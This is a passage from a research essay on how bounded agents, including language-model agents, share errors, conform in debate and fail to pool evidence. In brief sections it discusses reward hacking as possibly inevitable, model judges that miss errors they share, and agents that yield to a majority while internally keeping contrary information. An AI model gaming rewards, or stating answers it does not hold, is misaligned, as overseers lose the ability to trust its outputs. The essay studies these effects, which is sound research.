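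If both parties meet the condition for long enough, they agree within *ε* on all but a fraction *δ* of days after at most 1/(*ε*²*δ*) rounds of conversation. This matches Aaronson's bound for perfect Bayesians. When *ε* and *δ* are both 0.1, the limit is 1,000 rounds. If they exchange recommended treatments instead of probabilities, and stop once each considers the other's choice nearly as good as its own, the limit falls to 100. Their final predictions are also more accurate than either party's first ones.

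The doctor and the model can manage this because they see many cases and learn the outcome of each. When questions repeat and feedback is prompt, limited computing power does little to justify lasting disagreement. But two people arguing about sea levels in 2100 will not learn who was right in time to adjust.

### Many agents and many objectives

Aran Nayebi extends Aaronson's approach to *N* agents, human and artificial, who must agree on *M* objectives and may start from different priors. He uses this to model AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act according to human intentions and values. Each agent estimates how well an outcome satisfies each objective, such as honesty or privacy. The group counts as aligned when, for every objective, all the agents' estimates are within a small distance of one another with high probability.

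Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, gives a lower bound for the hardest cases. Even perfect reasoners with unlimited computing power would have to exchange at least on the order of

*M* · *N*² · log(1/*ε*)

bits. By this formula, doubling the number of objectives doubles the cost, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it.

The dependence on objectives is plausible, since agents can agree on one objective without learning anything about an unrelated one. The dependence on the square of the number of agents is doubtful. The proof in Nayebi (2025), *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, gives each agent a private number and requires all agents to agree on a quantity proportional to the total. It derives a minimum amount of communication for each pair and adds these minimums over all pairs.

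But a single message can serve many pairs. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, yet they could pass a running total along a chain in 99 messages and send the result back in 99 more. The messages would have to be somewhat longer to keep rounding errors small, but the total amount of data sent would still grow only slightly faster than the number of agents, and much more slowly than its square.

Either way, the bound is prohibitive only if there are extremely many agents or objectives. Nayebi recommends agreeing on a small set of values instead of trying to specify all of them, and this advice holds with or without the square.

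Bounded agents that rely on sampling may also miss rare events. Nayebi shows that two agents whose priors differ by a small amount *ν* may need on the order of 1/*ν* samples before they start talking. If they differ only over a one-in-a-million disaster, that means about a million samples. So limited sampling will leave some rare cases unchecked. Nayebi goes further than the mathematics supports and concludes that reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well in ways its designers did not intend, is inevitable in large state spaces. Whether a system exploits the unchecked cases depends on how it chooses its actions, which the model doesn't describe.

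The model is intended as a best case, in which agents report honestly and each knows how the others' information depends on the state of the world. It does not cover deception, whether the objectives are good, or whether an agent that agrees on the scores will act on them. It also concerns agreement rather than understanding, so an AI system that predicted people's judgements perfectly but scored the outcomes differently would count as misaligned.

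### Disagreement about who makes mistakes

Agents that can't calculate exactly have something new to disagree about. Robin Hanson's *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003) studies agents that would like to be Bayesians with a common prior but make errors because their computing power is limited. In Aaronson's summary, if two such agents agree to disagree about some quantity, then under certain assumptions they must also disagree about something independent of the state of the world.

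A small extension of Aumann's proof shows where this comes from. Suppose it is common knowledge that one agent estimates a quantity at 0.8 and the other at 0.5. If both agents calculated perfectly, their estimates would have the same average across *P*, the set of states used in that proof. The actual gap must therefore come from their errors:

average error of agent 1 − average error of agent 2 = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3

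At least one of the agents is off by 0.15 or more on average. An agent's average error depends on how it calculates across all the states in *P*, not on which of them is the true one. To stand by its estimate of 0.8, the first agent has to believe that the second underestimates by about 0.3, while the second, to stand by its own, has to believe that the first overestimates by that much.

Two such agents may be disagreeing about whose reasoning is better, even if they think they are disagreeing about the economy. More economic data may not settle this, so they would do better to check each other's work or compare how well they solve problems with known answers. This argument applies only if they share a prior.

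### Modelling agents that model back

To correct for a rival's mistakes, an agent needs a model of how the rival thinks. If the rival is also modelling the agent, each model has to contain a model of the other, and so on without end. Aaronson describes this as a storage problem. If two brains can each store *n* bits, either would seem to need more than *n* bits to represent all the states the two could be in.

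He leaves this puzzle unsolved but gives reasons to think it matters less in practice. Most of what a brain stores is irrelevant to any one conversation. Beliefs about beliefs may also become simpler with each further level. Alice may have little idea what shaped Bob's opinions about the world, but a good idea what shaped his opinions about her opinions of his opinions, because he had few ways to form them.

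Another way to handle the regress is to cut it off at a fixed depth, as Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi did in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2005). They extended the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of an agent that plans without knowing the exact state of its environment. In their interactive POMDP, a level-0 agent treats other agents as part of the environment. A level-1 agent has beliefs about which level-0 model fits each of the others, a level-2 agent has beliefs about level-1 models, and so on.

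Before it can act, an agent must work out what each of these models would do. With *m* models at every level, reasoning at level *l* requires solving on the order of *m*ˡ ordinary planning problems. For ten models per level, that is 100 problems at level 2 and a million at level 6, so a computer a thousand times faster would add only three levels. Each planning problem can also be intractable, since planning in a POMDP is PSPACE-hard.

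Sometimes no amount of computing power is enough to predict another agent's behavior. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Dean Foster and Peyton Young studied games such as matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. An opponent can exploit a predictable player, so in equilibrium both choose at random with even odds.

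Now suppose each player's payoffs shift by small random amounts that only that player knows. A rational player will almost always find one side at least slightly better, given her prediction of her opponent, and will choose it with certainty. If her opponent expects even odds, his prediction is wrong. If he correctly predicts her choice, he will pick the side that beats it. But if she had correctly predicted that, she would have chosen differently.

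Foster and Young proved that there are games like this in which at least one player keeps making substantially wrong predictions, whatever learning rules the players use. The result applies to players who learn about each other only from their actions. It doesn't rule out mutual prediction among agents with shared goals, who can tell each other what they plan to do.

Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein found conditions under which perfect reasoners can learn to predict one another, in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). A Bayesian can learn to predict another agent if its prior gives positive probability to that agent's actual behavior. This is hard to arrange, because an agent that reasons about every member of a class is usually too complex to belong to the class.

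Their solution gives all the agents access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. For example, an agent can ask whether a program will output 1 with probability greater than *p*. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly *p*, in which case it may answer at random.

This exception prevents a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program will output 1 more than half the time, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle's behavior is consistent with its rules.

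With a reflective oracle, a class of agents can include perfect reasoners about that same class. This is consistent with Foster and Young because their players' payoffs can take any value in a continuous range, and no prior can give every such value a positive probability. No real machine can run a reflective oracle. A computer can approximate one increasingly well, but it has no general way to tell when a particular answer is final.

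### What faster agents would still get wrong

The table shows what would happen to the failures in the earlier models if agents could calculate without limit but kept the same memory, links, messages and priors.

| Failure | What the agents lack | Would unlimited computation remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Averagers count the same evidence several times | The ability to trace opinions to their sources | Yes, if they share a prior, know the network and remember what they heard |
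| Diners copy a wrong choice | Access to one another's tips | No, they already calculate exactly |
| Doctors abandon the better drug | Further trials of it | No, they already interpret their results correctly |
| Jurors forget opposing reasons | Memory | No, they would still have to discard reasons |
| Doctors ignore colleagues who disagree | Knowledge of who is reliable | Partly, because exact reasoners can still come to trust different sources |
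| Editors consult only familiar referees | Attention | No, they could still consult only one at a time |
| Doctors draw opposite conclusions from a blood marker | A shared view of what it means | No, their priors would still differ |

More computing power would therefore remove only some of the failures. Better memory, freer communication or new kinds of evidence would do more to remove the rest.

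The benefit also depends on who gets the extra computing power. An agent that becomes much faster than its rivals can simulate them in more detail, but if they all become faster together, each has more complicated rivals to predict. In Aaronson's puzzle, neither brain could hold a complete model of the pair even if both had twice the storage.

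## Does it happen in every network?

The failures described so far occur in particular networks and under particular ways of reasoning. The generality claim is that they can arise in any network of bounded agents, which could mean any of these:

- For every network, some limited way of reasoning and some evidence will lead the agents to a false belief. This is true, but almost trivially so.
- Every limited way of reasoning leads to a false belief in every network. This is false.
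- In every network, agents learn much less than their pooled evidence would allow. This is true under certain conditions, even for agents who reason perfectly.

### Failure is possible anywhere

Suppose a factory's engineers are looking for the cause of a fault. They consider only a worn bearing and a bad sensor, but the real cause is a software error. Updating by Bayes' rule will never lead them to the software error, however they are linked and however much data they collect, because they all gave it a probability of zero. This kind of failure is therefore possible in any network, but the network doesn't cause it, since a lone engineer with the same two hypotheses would make the same mistake.

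Agents who would each have succeeded alone can also fail together, which is more interesting. Suppose two investigators each get a new clue every day about a yes-or-no question, and each clue is right 70% of the time. An investigator working alone could keep a running total, adding 1 for each "yes" clue and subtracting 1 for each "no" clue. (This is Bayesian reasoning in log odds, where independent pieces of evidence add up.) Her total would eventually settle on the correct side of zero.

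Now suppose that every evening the investigators exchange totals, and each adds the other's total to her own as if it were new evidence. If both clues on the first day say "yes", both totals are 2 that evening. If both clues on the second day say "no", each total drops to 1, but adding them together brings both back to 2. After the first day on which their clues agree, no later evidence can change their minds. They are wrong forever with probability

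0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²) ≈ 16%

The same rule can make a false belief permanent in any strongly connected network of two or more agents, meaning one where information can travel from every agent to every other, directly or through intermediaries. Each round of exchange at least doubles the weight of old evidence relative to new, so misleading early evidence can outweigh everything that follows.

### Naive agents can still learn the truth

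A different rule, which is no harder to follow, avoids this trap. Jadbabaie, Molavi and colleagues (2012), in *Non-Bayesian social learning*, studied agents who use Bayes' rule for their own evidence but make no attempt to work out where their neighbours' beliefs came from. In each period, agent *i* forms the belief

new belief = *a*ᵢᵢ × (own belief after Bayesian updating) + Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ × (neighbour *j*'s last belief)

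where the sum runs over *i*'s neighbours and the weights add up to 1. These agents count the same evidence many times. They nevertheless all learn the truth if the network is strongly connected and their evidence jointly identifies the right answer, even if no agent could have identified it alone.

For example, an outbreak may be due to a virus, a bacterium or a toxin. One doctor has a test that shows only whether it is a virus, and another has a test that shows only whether it is a toxin. The cause is a bacterium. On her own, the first doctor ends up split evenly between bacterium and toxin, and the second between virus and bacterium. They then exchange beliefs repeatedly, each giving equal weight to her own updated belief and the other's last one. Every exchange puts some credence back on the cause that a doctor's own test excludes. When she repeats the test, that credence moves to the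 remaining causes, mostly to the bacterium. After ten exchanges both doctors are 88% sure that it is a bacterium, and they continue to approach certainty, whereas an ideal reasoner would have been certain after one exchange.

The method works because averaging does not change the group's influence-weighted average credence in the truth, as in the DeGroot model. But an agent's own evidence raises her credence in the truth on average, as long as the evidence still surprises her at all. The group's average therefore tends to rise until nobody's evidence is surprising. By then the agents agree, and only the true answer fits what all of them have seen.

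The naive averagers in Golub and Jackson's model received all their evidence at the start, so an overly influential agent's error could mislead the group permanently. Here the influential agent also keeps receiving evidence, so her errors cancel out over time.

The result depends on several conditions, each of which can fail in practice. *On Non-Bayesian Social Learning* (2011), which analyzes the same rule, assumes, among other things, that the network is strongly connected, that each agent gives some weight to its own updated belief, and that at least one agent initially gives the truth some probability.

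- **Information can travel between all agents.** This fails when groups have no contact, or when an influential source speaks but never listens. The links need not all be active at once. Parasnis, Franceschetti and Touri (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning on Random Digraphs with Aperiodically Varying Network Connectivity*, proved that agents can learn the truth in many networks whose links keep changing.
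- **New evidence keeps arriving, and agents use it.** Diners who get one tip each do not meet this condition, and neither do doctors who have all stopped testing a drug.
- **The evidence jointly rules out every false answer.** Molavi and Jadbabaie, in *Aggregate Observational Distinguishability is Necessary and Sufficient for Social Learning*, make this the central condition. It fails when two theories predict the same data for everyone.
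- **Agents know what their evidence means.** The doctors who disagreed about a blood marker did not. Some error is tolerable here: *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Imperfect Private Signal Structure* (2019) proves that agents with suitably conservative assumptions about their evidence still learn the truth.
- **Somebody considers the truth possible.** One such engineer would have been enough in the factory, because averaging would have passed some of her credence to the others.
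- **Agents share their full beliefs and keep listening.** Mistrust can break this condition, and then camps may form even where everyone hears everyone. It also fails when agents see only one another's choices.

The last condition is probably the hardest to meet. People and firms often see what others do without learning how confident they are.

### Adding, averaging and forgetting

The investigators could also have learned the truth if they had averaged their totals instead of adding them. *A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning* (Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie, 2018) studies a broad family of rules with imperfect recall, under which an agent treats her neighbours' current beliefs as a summary of everything they have ever observed. An earlier version, *Foundations of non-Bayesian Social Learning* (2015), concludes that if imperfect recall is an agent's only departure from Bayesian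 reasoning, her rule is log-linear, meaning that she adds up log odds with some weight on each, as the investigators do.

Whether they learn then depends on the weights.

| Weight on each investigator's total in the evening exchange | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 (adding) | They become certain, and are wrong 16% of the time |
| ½ (averaging) | They learn the truth |
| ¼ (discounting) | They never become more than 84% confident, and they keep changing their minds |

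With a weight of ½, their shared total is always half the sum of all their clues. It favours the same answer as the full sum, so they choose as well as ideal reasoners would, but with too little confidence. After ten days with 13 clues for "yes" and 7 for "no", they would be 93% confident in "yes" when their evidence warrants 99%.

Averaging log odds also has a weakness that averaging probabilities does not. If an agent gives the truth a probability of zero, her log odds are minus infinity, and so are those of everyone who gives her any weight. She can therefore prevent the whole group from learning. Under Jadbabaie and colleagues' rule, a single agent who gives the truth a probability above zero can be enough for the group to learn it.

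### How much evidence a choice conceals

Agents who see only each other's choices can learn the truth and still waste nearly all of their evidence. In *Rational Groupthink* (2014), Harel, Mossel and colleagues studied exact Bayesians who act repeatedly. In one example, shops in separate towns sell the same new product, and demand is either high in every town or low in every town. Each day, each owner sees how many customers come in, sets a price, and sees the other shops' prices but not their customer numbers.

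Every owner eventually learns the truth from her own customers, so the question is how quickly. If the chance of setting the wrong price after *t* days shrinks roughly like e^(−*rt*), then *r* is the speed of learning. A hundred shops that shared their customer data would learn a hundred times as fast as one. For shops that see only prices, and whose evidence follows a normal distribution, Harel and colleagues' formula limits the speed of *n* shops to

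4*n* / (√*n* + 1)²

times the speed of a single shop. For four shops the limit is 1.8, for a hundred it is 3.3, and it never reaches 4. So a group of any size eventually learns more slowly than four shops that share their data.

The limit comes from the chance that a wrong consensus survives. Suppose demand is high, but the first few days are slow, so all the owners set the low price. An owner who then sees many customers has reason to raise her price. But nobody else has raised theirs, which suggests that the other shops have not seen much demand. Each further day without a change strengthens that inference, so she needs more and more evidence of her own before she raises her price.

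With a hundred shops, the evidence an owner needs to change her price grows 82% as fast as her own evidence does on average. The wrong consensus therefore survives if every owner has slightly worse luck than average. All hundred are unlikely to, but adding more shops does not make this much less likely, because their unchanged prices then count as more evidence and each owner needs less bad luck to keep her own price.

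During such an episode, each owner would correctly be nearly certain that demand is high if she considered only the evidence from her own customers. So the owners share an error although none of them has reasoned badly. The error is temporary, because someone eventually sees enough customers to raise her price, and the others notice.

This can start early. Harel and colleagues consider a fixed amount of daily evidence spread over more and more shops. If one day's pooled evidence would give the right answer 84% of the time, the first day's majority in a large group is right about 79% of the time. Over any fixed number of later days, the chance that every owner follows that majority approaches 1 as the group grows. After ten days, a large enough group would therefore still be right only about 79% of the time, although its pooled evidence would have been right 99.9% of the time.

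### From one network to all of them

Harel and colleagues assumed that every agent sees every other and cares only about the present. Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2021), in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*, dropped both assumptions. They proved that in any strongly connected network, regardless of its size or how patient its agents are, the speed of learning is at most twice the log-likelihood ratio of the strongest possible signal (the largest change in log odds that a single signal can cause). If each signal is right 90% of the time, the limit is 2 × log 9 ≈ 4.4, while an agent alone learns at a speed of about 0.51. A thousand agents therefore learn no faster than ten who share their signals, and at least 99% of the thousand agents' information is wasted.

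The proof is by contradiction. In a strongly connected network all agents must learn at the same speed, because anyone could copy a neighbour who was learning faster. Suppose that this speed exceeded the limit. The evidence in other people's choices would then grow faster than anyone's private evidence could, and everyone would eventually ignore their own signals. But then their choices would carry no new information, so that evidence could not keep growing.

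Agents can learn faster in a network that is not strongly connected. If one agent watches many others who watch nobody, the others act on independent evidence, so the more of them there are, the faster the watcher learns. But only the watcher benefits. Huang and colleagues proved that at least one agent is subject to the limit in every finite network, because some strongly connected group, perhaps a single agent, always sees nobody outside it.

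The theorem concerns the long run, but the losses can appear sooner. Huang and colleagues calculated the first ten periods for agents arranged in a line, each seeing one neighbour on either side. These agents did worse than five agents who shared their signals, however long the line was.

None of this is due to limits on reasoning, since the agents are exact Bayesians. They learn slowly because a choice reveals so little about the evidence behind it. Brandl (2025), in *The Social Learning Barrier*, proved that no other way of reasoning would remove the limit for everyone. For any network and any rules, including crude ones and ones that a central planner designs, the slowest agent's speed is at most a constant that depends only on the quality of the signals. When signals are right with probability *p*, the constant is

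(2*p* − 1) × log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

When signals are right 90% of the time, this limit is about 1.76, so a thousand agents in a strongly connected network cannot all learn as fast as four agents who share their signals.

Brandl identifies a conflict between choosing well and informing others. To make very few mistakes when A is right, agents must stay with A whenever everyone else chooses it, even if their own signals favour B. But if they are all that reluctant to leave A, there is some chance that they will settle on it permanently when B is right.

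A planner can manage this conflict but not remove it. In a large group where everyone sees everyone, each agent can act on her own signals when they are decisive and otherwise copy the previous period's majority. With signals that are right 75% of the time, agents learn nearly four times as fast this way as they would alone. But selfish agents would not keep to the plan, because each would make fewer mistakes by always copying the majority.

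The limit disappears if choices can carry more information. In Brandl's example, each answer has two equally good actions, so an agent can encode her latest signal in her choice between them. The group then learns as fast as if neighbours shared their signals.

That helps to explain why Jadbabaie and colleagues' naive agents use their evidence much better than these rational ones. The more important difference is that the naive agents tell one another their full beliefs. Harel and colleagues attribute the contrast to different assumptions about rationality, but Brandl's limit applies to irrational agents too.

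Waste on this scale does not always matter. A lone agent whose signals are right 90% of the time has about a four-in-a-million chance of being wrong after 20 periods, so a group that learns hardly any faster will still almost always be right. The waste matters more when signals are weak, rare or expensive, or when a decision cannot wait.

### When the answer keeps changing

Waiting also doesn't help if the answer changes in the meantime. In *Social Learning in a Dynamic Environment*, Dasaratha, Golub and Hak (2018) consider a quantity that drifts over time, such as the demand for a crop. In each period, agents receive a noisy signal of its current value and see their neighbours' recent estimates. The estimates are shared in full, but each one mixes new information with old, and the agent who sees it needs to separate the two.

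Dasaratha and colleagues use news media to illustrate the difficulty. Suppose the true value is 10, but one source that many outlets consult estimates it at 14. Each outlet also has its own independent information, which is as precise as the source's, and gives the two equal weight. With enough outlets, the errors in their own information cancel out, and their average estimate is 12. A reader who follows all of them cannot tell whether the value is 12 and the source was right, or the value is 10 and the source was too high.

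Now suppose that half the outlets have information three times as precise as the source's. They give it a weight of ¾, so their average is 11, while the average of the other half is still 12. A reader who knows how both groups form their estimates can remove the source's error:

2 × 11 − 12 = 10

If the weaker outlets then improved to match the better ones, all the outlets would average 11 and the reader could no longer recover the true value. The reader's estimate would be worse even though half the outlets had become more accurate and none had become less accurate.

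In the full model, the group's earlier shared estimate corresponds to the source. When each agent has enough neighbours at two different levels of signal quality, agents can subtract out that estimate, and a large group can do almost as well as if everyone knew the previous period's true value. When all signals have the same quality, agents cannot do this. The later version of the paper, *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State*, concludes that learning is then suboptimal on any network.

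Here, how agents reason matters as well as what they see. The reader had to give the less precise outlets a negative weight, which naive averaging never does. Any ordinary average of 11 and 12 lies between them, so a naive reader would miss the true value even with diverse sources. Dasaratha and colleagues found that naive agents generally fall short of good learning.

The table compares these results.

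| Result | Agents assumed | Networks covered | Kind of failure | Permanent or slow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineers | Nobody considers the true answer | All | Shared false belief | Permanent |
| The investigators | They add others' totals to their own | Strongly connected, two or more agents | Possible certainty in a falsehood | Permanent when it happens |
| Jadbabaie and colleagues | Bayesian about own evidence, then average beliefs | Strongly connected, with evidence that jointly identifies the truth | None in the long run | Can be slow |
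| Harel and colleagues | Exact Bayesians who see only choices and care only about the present | Everyone sees everyone | Most evidence wasted in large groups | Slow |
| Huang and colleagues | Exact Bayesians who see only choices, with any degree of patience | Strongly connected; at least one agent in any finite network | Most evidence wasted in large groups | Slow |
| Brandl | Any rules, but agents see only choices | All finite networks | At least one agent learns at a limited speed | Slow at best |
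| Dasaratha and colleagues | Bayesians with signals of equal quality | All | Old errors distort current estimates | Lasts as long as the answer keeps changing |

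## Shared errors and camps among language-model agents

In most of the models discussed so far, agents follow rules that a modeller wrote. Developers instead train a language model on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. How it responds to another agent's message depends on that training, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

A language-model agent is a language model with a task, a record of earlier events, and a way to act, such as sending messages. It is bounded because, apart from what it learned in training, it can use only the text that fits in its context window, which is the text it can process at one time. Groups of these agents often consist of copies of one model, and even different models learn from much of the same text. The agents in a group may therefore make the same mistakes before they exchange any messages.

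### Mistakes that models share before they talk

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, the average pair did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if errors were random. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

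This makes voting among models less reliable. Suppose three models are each right 70% of the time on four-option questions, and whether one errs has no bearing on whether the others do. Exactly two will err on 19% of questions. If they pick wrong answers at random, they will pick the same one and outvote the correct model on 6% of all questions. At Helm's rate of agreement, they will do so on 11%.

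Models may also share errors for reasons other than common training. Question writers make some wrong answers tempting on purpose, so people who have never met would also agree on errors more often than chance. If the official answer to a question is wrong, all the models that give the right one will appear to share a mistake. But neither explanation accounts for another finding by Kim and colleagues, that two models from the same company on HuggingFace agreed on errors about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same architecture about 8 points more often, with other differences held constant.

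More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models of the given accuracy would choose the same option if they erred independently and at random. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on 0.8² + 0.2²/3 ≈ 65% of them. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.15/0.35, or a little over 0.4.

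Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise. Errors in the answer key might explain some of it, since better models are more likely to agree on the true answer.

Shared errors matter when one model checks another's work, because a judge that makes the same mistake will mark it as correct. Goel and colleagues ran a test with 9 judges and 39 other models. After allowing for differences in accuracy, they found that judges still gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Asking a second model to check the first therefore offers less protection than it seems to.

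Models with different weaknesses can teach each other more. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on the answers of weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger model improved most on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. Even after training on the true answers, the stronger model got some test questions wrong that the weaker model got right. When trained on the weaker model's answers instead, the stronger model answered 42% of those questions correctly.

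### What correlation does to a vote

If *n* estimates have errors of the same typical size, and every pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, then averaging them reduces noise as much as averaging

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates. With *ρ* = 0 this is simply *n*. As *n* grows, it approaches 1/*ρ* and never exceeds it.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. For comparison, it cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the formula, the three models' forecasts together are worth 1.2 independent ones, and adding more models with equally correlated errors could not raise that above 1.3.

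Part of the 0.77 correlation probably comes from surprising events rather than from the models' training. If an event surprises everyone, all forecasts miss in the same direction, and even ideal forecasters with the same information would have perfectly correlated errors. The human figures also come from other research, whose questions may have been more or less predictable.

In a yes-or-no vote, correlated errors can do more damage than the formula suggests. Suppose 60 of every 100 questions are easy, and every model gets them right. The other 40 are misleading, and each model independently has a 60% chance of being wrong on each. A single model is right 76% of the time. The table compares a vote among such models with a vote among equally accurate models whose errors are fully independent.

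| Number of voters | Majority is right if errors are independent | Majority is right if errors fall on misleading questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 76% |
| 3 | 85% | 74% |
| 101 | Almost 100% | 61% |

On a misleading question most models are wrong, so adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. The correlation in this example is 0.47, so by the formula, 3 of these models are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones and 101 are equivalent to 2.1. This suggests that adding models brings a small gain, when it actually brings a loss. Predicting the result of a large vote requires knowing how often most models err on the same question, which a correlation between pairs does not show.

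Shared errors can also do harm when no vote is taken. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random, used it to rank the same applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants presumably deserved rejection, because firms with perfect judgement would also reject the same unqualified people.

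### What debate adds to a vote

In a typical debate experiment, each agent first answers alone. It then reads the other agents' answers and reasoning before answering again, sometimes for several rounds. The group's final answer is the majority answer.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed ten different groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The groups debated samples of 100 questions from each of three tests for two rounds, with five repetitions. The table compares the majority answer after debate with a vote on the agents' first answers.

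| Test | Groups that did worse after debate | Groups that did better | Largest fall | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 10 | 0 | 8.0 points | None |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 7 | 3 | 12.0 points | 5.6 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4 | 6 | 6.8 points | 4.4 points |

Many of these changes are no larger than their standard errors, and the groups overlap in membership, so the ten falls on one test are not independent findings. But the largest fall, from 40% to 28% on MMLU for a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents, is well beyond the margin of error.

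Mixed groups also made poor use of their best member. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 74.8% on CommonsenseQA. In a group with two Mistral agents, which scored 41.6% alone, the vote was right 62.4% of the time before debate and 59.4% after. If the Mistral agents' errors were independent and spread evenly over the five options, a GPT agent outvoted by both should have favoured its own answer by odds of about 1.5 to 1. The prompts did not say which models gave the other answers, so the GPT agent had no direct way to know that its own was more likely to be right.

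A fall in accuracy after debate may not be caused by the debate, because agents also change their answers when they reconsider alone. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five GPT-4o agents questions on which the agents disagreed. In 37% of cases, an agent changed its answer without any information about the others. In 29.3% of the remaining cases, the agent switched to another agent's answer after seeing what the others had chosen. Some of these switches corrected an error, and in the main experiment corrections outnumbered harmful changes when another agent had the right answer. Wynn and colleagues had no group that reconsidered alone, so their figures combine both kinds of change.

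*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) included such a group. Each debate used three copies of one model, and the study tested three models of 8 to 10 billion parameters. In the control condition, the same agents reconsidered the same questions for the same number of rounds but never saw one another's answers.

Three rounds of debate raised accuracy over the first vote by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen and Gemma. Llama's gain of 0.5 points may be due to chance. But debating agents agreed unanimously on a wrong answer more often than agents that reconsidered alone, by 3.1 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama.

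Accuracy and unanimous error can rise together because a wrong majority vote counts as one error whether it is two to one or three to zero. When a group began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, it adopted the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. The result of the vote is the same in those cases, but after the debate users no longer see the split that would have given them a reason to check the answer.

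Many of these unanimous mistakes are not strictly shared errors. If two of three copies were wrong from the start, the group's evidence arguably favoured the wrong answer. A debate that turns a correct majority into a wrong one is a clearer case of shared error. Some of Wynn and colleagues' groups must have done this, since their accuracy fell, though changes that agents make on their own may explain part of the fall.

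Among groups that started out divided, 94% to 99% became unanimous in twelve-round debates, compared with about 36% when members never communicated. By the formula for *n*ₑ, three agents were equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 independent voters after debating, and between 1.70 and 2.10 without communication.

A lone dissenter may still be right to adopt the majority's answer. If three agents each have a 70% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question and err independently, then when two agree against the third, the two are right 70% of the time. Switching does harm later, as in a cascade, when someone counts three independent votes although the dissenter copied the other two.

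### Why agents give way

Batra and colleagues also examined when an agent changes its answer. They interrupted agents that had read the others' messages but had not yet written any reasoning, and made them answer at once. Among the Qwen agents that would go on to change their answers in a debate, 65% already gave the new answer at this point, compared with 22% of those that would change their answers while reconsidering alone. The gap was similar for Gemma and smaller for Llama.

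An agent's written explanation for changing its mind is therefore often a justification for a choice it has already made. A reader of the transcript who treats that explanation as a second, independent argument counts the first agent's argument twice.

The agents are influenced by more than how many others give an answer. When Batra and colleagues showed Qwen agents either another agent's bare answer or only its reasoning, the reasoning had about twice as much influence. When they labelled another agent's text as the receiving agent's own earlier answer, without changing the text itself, the odds in favour of that text's answer rose by a factor of between two and four.

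Agents also responded to information about a source's reliability. Batra and colleagues described the source as either a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong or poor record on similar questions.

| Factor by which the odds of adopting the source's answer rose | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong record instead of poor | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| Professor instead of ordinary person | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

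All three models gave more weight to a record of being right than to a title. That is sensible, but the experimenters supplied the records. In most groups, agents would have to work out how reliable the others are, and O'Connor and Weatherall's doctors formed camps because they used agreement as a substitute for that knowledge.

When an agent gives way, it may keep the information that supported its first answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) compares such agents to the people in Solomon Asch's experiments who went along with a unanimous group, and asks whether they change their minds or only their statements. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) introduced BenchForm, a benchmark for this kind of conformity. *Silent Dissent* used questions that require an intermediate fact. For example, naming the capital of the country where someone was born requires first identifying the country.

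In all four models tested, agents that yielded to the majority still represented their original intermediate fact in their internal activity. This held even when the researchers hid or removed the agents' earlier answers, so the agents were not just rereading the fact from those answers.

Detecting a fact in an agent's internal activity does not prove that the agent still uses it. Batra and colleagues could tell from Qwen's internal activity whether it was reading about a professor or an ordinary person, although the difference hardly affected its answers. *Silent Dissent* offers stronger evidence for two Qwen models, which returned to their original answers when researchers injected the fact's internal signal, but the same intervention did not work in Gemma. At least in those two Qwen models, the agents still held information that could have corrected a mistaken group, but their messages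 no longer conveyed it.

Wynn and colleagues tried to reduce conformity by telling agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers. The agents abandoned right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. This result suggests that the agents weren't conforming simply because nobody had asked them to be accurate, but an instruction in a prompt is a weak test of what training for accuracy would do.

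### A bias that appears only with experience

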